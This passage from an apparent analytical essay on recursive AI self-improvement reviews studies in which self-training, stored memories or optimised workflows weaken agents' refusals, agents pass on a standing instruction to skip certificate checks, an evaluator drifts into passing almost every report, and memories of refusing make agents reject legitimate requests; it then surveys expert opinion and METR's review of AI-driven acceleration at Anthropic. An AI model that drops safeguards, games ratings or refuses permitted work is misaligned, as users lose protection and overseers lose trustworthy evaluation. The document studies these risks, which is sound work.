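| Shao and colleagues | Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights, after 500 steps of self-training | 96–99% | About 70–75% |

**Weights.** Liu and colleagues trained three small models, with one to four billion weights, using two existing methods in which a model learns from problems it sets itself. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests kept separate from the training. All three models' scores fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and levelled off later.

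Shao and colleagues found similar declines in larger models, even when the models' self-generated data contained nothing harmful. This is probably because these methods reward only correct solutions, so nothing in the training corrects a change to the weights that improves solutions but also weakens refusals. The loss went beyond refusals in one agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. After retraining, it clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

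**Memory.** An agent can lose safe behaviour even if its weights stay the same. In the experiment in the table, a coding agent summarised strategies from its attempts to fix software bugs and received those summaries when it started a new task. The share of attacks that succeeded, meaning the agent wrote the harmful code requested, rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. A quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

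*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of experience stored in memory affected safety in agents whose weights stayed fixed. According to Pu and colleagues' account of the study, memories of completing harmless tasks made agents more likely to act unsafely. Memories of refusing had the opposite effect, but those agents also refused more legitimate requests. An agent that remembers mostly successes may learn that going ahead is the right response.

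An automatic search improved a coding workflow by trying variations and keeping those that scored well. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them. This seemingly harmless change made the workflow less safe because the combining step selected for detail, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The starting workflow was already poor at refusing such requests, so the result shows only that a weak safeguard got weaker.

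Shao and colleagues' results on tools are less relevant here because the experiment did not compare the same agents before and after a series of changes. Agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of test cases on average. This shows that agents write insecure tools and reuse them, but not that they become less safe as they change.

### Separating the change from bad luck

An agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so a failure after an update may not be caused by the update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running agents in pairs, in which only one agent could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. Both agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, medical records and other files.

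The self-changing agent first did ordinary tasks that rewarded it for being thorough or efficient. The researchers then switched off its ability to change and gave both agents new tasks in which the habit it had learned might do harm. For example, an agent that has learned to collect every relevant record before a medical appointment might do the same when an employer asks a simple question. The agents could complete every test task safely, without breaking a rule.

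The self-changing agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also had safety failures that an AI judge traced to their earlier changes, on tasks where their twins stayed safe. These results do not show how often such failures would happen in everyday use, because Das and colleagues revised the tasks to find cases in which only the self-changing agent failed.

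The clearest evidence that a fault can pass from one version to the next comes from Hyperagents, a system in which an agent rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of rewriting. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted tasks involving websites with untrustworthy security certificates. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check, which programs use to confirm that they have reached the real website. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

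### How far the evidence goes

These experiments all found change in the same direction, but they are a poor guide to how large the change would be at a leading AI company. Most of the models were small or are now old. The training rewarded only ability, whereas companies also train for safety and test a model before using it widely. Most of the tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and a model could keep refusing them while becoming less willing to accept correction, or the reverse.

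Self-improvement can also make a model safer if the process selects for safety. Pu and colleagues describe a method that, in each round, keeps the candidate with the largest gain in safety, provided it still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions. Each of the four models tested completed one to three successful rounds. This suggests that the declines elsewhere resulted partly from what the researchers chose to reward, although three rounds is a short run.

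Few studies follow a system for long. Pu and colleagues compared several leading studies of self-improvement, which ran for 15 self-edits, 20 or 40 rounds of experience, two training cycles and 100 search iterations. These units are not equivalent, since one training cycle can change a model far more than one edit to its code. Studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement focused on gains in ability, so evidence about safety is scarcest for the systems closest to full recursion.

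Gong and colleagues warn that a failure in the final version of a system does not show that risk built up gradually. The fault may have been there from the start, and researchers can find out only by testing saved copies of earlier versions. Shao and colleagues measured safety at intervals in two experiments. In one, safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training. In the other, which simulated a customer service agent, safety stayed steady for about 50 rounds and had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the timing is more informative than the exact rates.

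### Changes that are safe only separately

Even if a test could reliably show that each update is safe, the updates may not be safe in combination. Gong and colleagues list this as an open problem. Suppose one update lets an agent remember passwords so that it can log in without asking, and another lets it quote from its memory when it writes emails. Neither update alone would cause the agent to email someone a password, but an agent with both may do so.

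A company could catch this by testing the complete system after every update, but it would have to think of the right test. Testing every combination of updates in advance soon becomes impossible. Twenty optional updates allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

Liu and colleagues show what a partial guarantee might look like. They identified the fewer than 2 percent of a model's internal features that contribute most to refusals, and added a training penalty for changing them. They proved that if the measured change in these features stays below ε, the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests changes by at most *C*√ε, where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. Halving this limit therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter. They report that the method preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. The guarantee covers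 only refusals, and it is useful only if *C* is small enough for the bound to rule anything out.

### Fifty rounds

A small risk in each round of self-improvement can become a large risk over many rounds. Suppose a system has some safety property, such as reliably refusing to help with weapons, and keeps it through each round with probability 0.99. The probability that it still has the property after 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For a 95 percent chance of keeping it through all 50 rounds, the risk of losing it in each round would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 1,000, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95.

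This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so that a system that has kept the property so far always faces the same 1 percent risk in the next round. It also assumes that a lost property never returns. Real systems could do better or worse:

- **Some designs may be sturdier than others.** If half of all systems never lose the property and the other half keep it with probability 0.98 per round, the average risk in the first round is still 1 percent. After 50 rounds, however, about 68 percent of the systems still have the property, because the fragile ones tend to fail early.
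- **Each round may weaken the system for the next.** If the risk starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per round, the chance of keeping the property for 50 rounds is only about 17 percent.

The experiments do not fit a constant risk well. In Liu and colleagues' models, the refusal rate fell from 97 to 72 percent over 500 steps. At a steady rate of decline, it would have fallen about 11 points in the first 200 steps, less than they observed. The same rate would almost eliminate refusals by step 5,000, but the decline had levelled off by step 500. The customer service agent was safe for many rounds until one event changed its behaviour, so a risk estimated from its first 50 rounds would have been far too low.

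Showing that the risk is low enough would also take a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system loses a property in fewer than one round in 1,000, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 independent rounds with no losses.

Repair between rounds can improve the odds. If a company tests the system after every round, catches nine out of ten losses and returns to the previous version whenever it catches one, the risk of an unnoticed loss falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per round. At that rate, the system has a 95 percent chance of getting through 50 rounds without an unnoticed loss. Returning to the previous version also gives up any improvements in the rejected one, so the company may prefer to repair the new version instead.

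So far, simple repairs have worked only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, far below the original 99.4. Adding a safety instruction to the optimised workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 percent. Each of these repairs reversed about a quarter of the drop in refusals. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models also failed to restore its original level of safety.

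Repeated repairs could still prevent the risk from growing without limit. If a lost property has an even chance of returning in each later round, the system will have it about 98 percent of the time in the long run. But the chance of at least one lapse in 50 rounds is still 39 percent, and one lapse may be too many if the faulty version does serious harm or interferes with its own repair.

A system can interfere with its own evaluation by accident. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, an agent's skills and the method of evaluating them changed together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points from the evaluation, an automatic measure of report quality began to pass almost every report. A company that relied on such a measure would not see any losses it needed to repair. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least one evaluator outside the process and using it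 to score old and new versions under the same conditions. That evaluator can still miss new kinds of failure, so developers would have to add tests over time and run them on the saved versions too.

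## What AI researchers know and believe about the risk

A company will keep adding tests and pay for an outside evaluator only if someone there thinks self-improvement could go wrong. Premise 3 is that the people in charge may not know about this risk. They can fail to know about it in four ways, and each defeats different safeguards.

### Four ways of not knowing

Some engineers may never have heard the argument that AI self-improvement is dangerous. They will not ask for a safeguard, and may switch one off because it seems to serve no purpose. Safeguards that other people impose can still work. For instance, a cap on computing power limits a training run whether or not the engineer knows why the cap exists. Human approval depends more on knowing the risk, because an approver who has never heard of it will probably check only that a change works.

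Other researchers may know the argument for the risk well and reject it. Most voluntary safeguards will not work with them, and explaining the argument again will not change that. Compulsory review is also weaker, since a reviewer who thinks the danger is imaginary can approve everything without breaking a rule. A promise to stop if a particular event occurs may still work, because someone who is sure the event will never happen gives up nothing by promising.

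A developer may also accept the argument but not know how close its own system is to the danger. Capability thresholds fail in this case, but isolation and computing limits still work because neither requires anyone to assess the model.

Lastly, the danger may be one nobody has described. Developers cannot train a model to avoid such a danger, add it to a monitor's list or write a test for it. Limiting what the system can reach might still contain the danger, though nobody could confirm this in advance.

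A public warning can reach people who have never met the argument. It tells a developer nothing new about that developer's own model.

### How many experts know the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to measure how well AI experts know the basic ideas of AI safety. The survey drew answers from 111 people, about 10 percent of those invited. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Field asked "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" and offered five answers, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

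One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI systems to improve themselves unprompted. Of the respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of it, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had "heard of" it.) More respondents knew the alignment problem. A third had at most heard of it, and 47 percent knew it fairly well or better.

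Researchers can know the idea of "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term. About half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of what the term means. 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

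Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Some of the answers fit this. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Some of the correlations are also weak. The one between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

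Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the same statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading the argument should have had more effect, though one short passage is a weak test. None of the statements mentioned self-improvement, so the survey shows what experts knew about related ideas but not what they thought of self-improvement itself.

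### Company researchers and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked them directly about self-improvement. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits.

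According to the paper, 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field asked how worried they were about it compared with other AI risks and then sorted the answers, rather than having them rank a fixed list. The sorting matters because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts only 14 in the paper's own chart who saw it as a serious or primary risk, though that is still a majority. Field used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts for the charts, and no second person checked the other categories.

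The question covered any AI system "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which is a much lower bar than recursive self-improvement. Most interviewees worried that such systems would amplify every other risk (18 transcripts) or that people and institutions would fail to keep up (17). Far fewer were confident of an intelligence explosion. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth. If the count of 20 is right, at least 11 people both ranked the risk among the worst and doubted that growth would be explosive.

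Company and university researchers differed mainly over how hard the remaining steps would be. Those at companies mostly expected to automate AI research by improving present methods, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. In a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers.

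They also differed in how freely they talked about it. Everyone at a leading company said people regularly discussed it at work. One academic said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it at all.

Interviewees offered several explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, and once there they see it exceed expectations firsthand. The companies also depend on investors, who reward bold predictions, whereas academics work under reviewers who reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. These are reasons to discount the views of both groups. Company researchers have better evidence about current systems but also more to gain from believing in them.

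### The intelligence explosion question

AI Impacts, a research group, has a longer record of surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey, which collected 2,778 responses. The group gave about 300 of the respondents a version of Good's argument, which claimed that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. It then asked them, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

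In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent rated the chance that the argument is correct as "about even", meaning 41 to 60 percent. But the 2016 answers varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent chose "about even", and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

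Respondents were more cautious about a fast explosion. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. These medians had not changed since 2016 either, even though respondents had come to expect such machines sooner. The date by which they gave such machines an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was launched between the two surveys.

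These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems did far less of the research in 2023 than they do now. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. It defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that 26 percent thought this ability already existed, another 21 percent expected it within two years, and 3 percent said it would never come. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible.

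The results suggest that few published researchers dismiss the danger outright, but the question differs too much from the AI Impacts one to show whether that has changed. The 26 percent is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can develop its own successor without people. These respondents either disbelieved the company or had a looser idea of such a system in mind.

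### What the surveys cannot show

About 15 percent of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey, and 14 percent of those Field invited agreed to an interview. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no sign of a large bias. Field's interviews are more likely to be biased because ten interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement". A sample chosen this way cannot show how many researchers have never encountered the argument.

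Experts are also unreliable forecasters. Half of the AI Impacts respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The question format alone changed the forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task from 17 years away to 34. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a certain score on a hard programming test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

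A more basic problem with using these surveys to assess premise 3 is that they sampled researchers, while executives, security staff and officials make many of the decisions about safeguards. The questions were also about AI in general, so they could not show whether respondents knew how advanced their own company's systems were. And no questionnaire can list a danger that nobody has thought of.

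### People who build self-improving systems openly

Some researchers now pursue self-improvement as a goal in itself. In April 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in AI, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. Their proposal and website contained little about safety. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, objected that the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, accepted that they could have made safety more prominent and said that they would welcome research on it. But Zhuge thought recursive self-improvement was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a wide range of methods.

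Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as companies with the same goal. Recursive's website describes its staff as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence", so the company evidently knows that safety is an issue. But outsiders cannot learn from the word "safe" alone which safeguards the company has or what would make it stop.

Zhuge accepts the concern but disputes its urgency. This position is reasonable if self-improvement is at an early stage and researchers can tell when that stage ends. If they cannot tell, people who plan to add safeguards later may act too late.

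Some people who work on self-improvement would not recognise it under that name. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers use similar terms, such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play", for methods that differ enormously in ambition and risk. A model that revises one answer and a system that conducts AI research can both count as "self-improving". Someone who works on the first may reasonably see no danger in it, but then assume that the second is safe too.

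### Informed sceptics

Many people who know the argument have good reasons to doubt it, such as diminishing returns. Suppose a first round of self-improvement raises a system's ability by 20 percent, and each later round brings half the gain of the one before because the easy improvements are gone. Its ability would never reach 1.5 times the starting level. If every round instead brought 20 percent, its ability would double in four rounds. Good's argument depends on returns closer to the second case, and nobody has shown that they will be. Eleven of Field's interviewees mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

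Another doubt is whether models can produce valuable research ideas. A doctoral student told Field that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the valuable ideas in advance, so developers have no set of correct answers to train a model on. The student still expected AI to find significantly more efficient pre-training methods within a year or two. That would already be self-improvement, so this doubt is more about how far self-improvement can go than whether it will happen.

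A company researcher expected the change to be gradual and rejected the idea of a sudden event. If that is right, developers will have more time to react, though gradual change can also make it harder to tell when a system has passed a limit.

Others distrust the source of the warnings. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the evaluator METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how far AI had accelerated the company's work. Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check that evidence, and sceptics can reasonably give it less weight. Conitzer responds to the charge of hype by asking whether any company would advertise its product by describing the damage it could do. This is a fair defence of warnings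 about catastrophe, but a weaker defence of claims of rapid progress, which investors like to hear.

Researchers who have considered the risk and rejected it differ from those who don't know about it, because they can say what evidence would change their minds. In 22 of Field's 25 interviews, the researcher discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view. One wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. A developer who names such a test and watches for the result may be better protected than one who accepts the danger in general terms but never checks for it.

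Researchers can understand the risk and still oppose a particular safeguard. Field's interviewees disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a score on a programming test is easy to enforce, but a system could reach it without being able to improve itself. Several interviewees preferred compulsory reporting, which would let governments decide as the evidence came in.

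### Conditions for going ahead

Even people who know the argument and take it seriously may not know what they are guarding against. The working group that Conitzer joined at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 had to name specific, achievable conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. One member withdrew, objecting that he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were also sceptical, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once. One condition was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity, which is far from achievable now.

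A long list does not mean the members agree. Fixing software vulnerabilities might satisfy a member who expected a better version of today's AI, but not one who expected machines beyond human understanding. Conitzer thinks that such machines asking people for their views would be like an owner asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show what it wants for dinner, but it cannot understand the choice of country, or even much of what has happened after the move.

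Conitzer does not know who, if anyone, has thought carefully about which of these outcomes is likely. He would want it to be clear how to reason about them before anyone went ahead. This is one person's account of a small group at an event run by a safety organisation, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. But even this group, which was unusually interested in the danger, had no shared description of it. Any list of conditions they wrote could cover only the dangers that at least one of them had imagined.

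### Awareness after the warnings of 2026

By August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Field reports that they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

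More warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By November, critics were targeting Anthropic specifically, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

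These warnings are evidence of what people believe, but they do not show that the belief is true. A resignation is fairly strong evidence of sincerity, because the person gives up a job. The signatures show that concern was widespread, but not what share of staff agreed, since many employees may have declined to sign or never seen the statement. Even so, nobody can now plausibly say that the leaders of these companies have never heard the argument. If they go ahead without adequate safeguards, it must be for another reason, such as fear that a competitor will get there first.

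Awareness is harder to judge outside the leading American companies. A professor from China told Field in 2025 that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared mainly about applications. Field wrote in August 2026 that the debate had hardly reached Washington. The professor's account is one person's impression, and both accounts date from before the September warnings made general news. There is almost no evidence about small developers or about engineers whose work touches self-improvement only indirectly. An engineer may know the public argument well and still not see that a more efficient way of ordering training data is an example of self-improvement.

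At the leading companies, the more serious problem now is that researchers may accept the danger in general without knowing what their own systems are doing. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research" and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realized they no longer knew what they had been working on. These are individual remarks, but they come from people at companies that had endorsed a public warning about automated research.

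Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to detect this loss of understanding. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. Such an audit would work even if the staff had never heard of an intelligence explosion, because it tests their knowledge of their own work. But they would have to explain a model's behavior only as far as the field already understands it, so they could pass without knowing how capable their next model would be.

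## Whether developers can tell how far their own systems have got

Developers who accept that the danger is real still have to measure how close their own systems are to it. Anthropic is the best-documented case. In 2026 it published two reports on the risk from automated research and let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, check its reasoning. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, but at the end neither organisation could say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

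### The February report

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.

METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

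A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the stage before full automation. If AI did half of a company's research in almost no time and people did the other half at their usual speed, the next model would arrive in about half the usual time. The staff could still truthfully report that AI had not replaced them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, drops the complaint about presentation but keeps the objection about partial automation. Anthropic's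 conclusion was probably right, but the best evidence for it came after the release, when any evidence against it would also have appeared.

### The August report

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its second risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident about this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

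A saturated test no longer provides evidence that a model is safe, though it does not show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been using low scores to argue that its models could not do certain research tasks, and it lost this argument as the models learned to do them. That left it relying mostly on judgement about how much the models helped, which METR had already criticised in the first report.

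### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published their results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, figures on how efficient training methods had become, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

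The main public result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's own judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

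METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports its tentative estimate as about 80 percent. AI's role is less certain than the acceleration itself. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people and did little of the research alone, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had already sped up in 2024, apparently with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can therefore speed up progress even when AI is doing little of the research.

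The size of the acceleration also depends on which results go into the calculation. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

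METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because a return to normal would then look like acceleration. It could also be too high for research in general, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It could be too low if the pace had risen again recently, or if further automation was about to raise it.

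METR found no bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A team with less access would presumably have ended up with one of METR's earlier views.

### What outsiders could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal for such an important question.

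Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

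This is a reasonable defence, but it lets the company that owns the evidence decide how much of it anyone else can use. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already questioned whether METR could hold Anthropic to account while depending on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

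Secrecy explains only part of the uncertainty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment. Publishing everything would have let more people debate those interpretations, but it would not have provided a measurement that Anthropic itself lacked.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

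One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, measured against both the pace without AI's help and the fastest pace before such help began. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR also judged that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

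Some of this disagreement may come from different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas the figure of 1.9 compares its pace with its past pace. Suppose AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). For AI to have doubled the pace at the same share, the total would have needed to be about 2.7, close to the top of METR's interval. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled its pace, even though its models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

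On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and the company's position under the scaling policy. The same month, after eight months of reports and reviews had failed to settle the question, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

### Surprised forecasters

METR's findings surprised many people who study AI progress for a living. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on them by the blogger thezvi, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too low, even if it should be compared only with the part of the acceleration due to AI, which was about 1.6 times in the calculation above.

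Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote after the report that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones points out that such forecasters belong to a small circle whose premises are contested, so their alarm is weak evidence about the future. Their surprise is still useful evidence for premise 3. They had followed the subject closely and underestimated the pace, partly because the most advanced models were available only inside the companies. As thezvi accepts, an observer who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one unusual jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

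He also thinks forecasters should not have been surprised, because the companies had been reporting acceleration for months. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. On this view, the forecasters had some of the evidence but did not believe it, so a safeguard that depends on convincing outsiders can fail even when a company is open about its progress.

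Others think benchmarks exaggerate progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt that when progress on tests doubles in speed, progress in everything else does too. The argument is weaker against the finding about Anthropic, since Naam uses little or no data from that company.

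### Tests that stop giving answers

METR's best-known measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks. To measure that, testers would have to invent tasks that take an expert months, and pay people to attempt them to find out how long they take. The models might have improved again by the time the testers finished.

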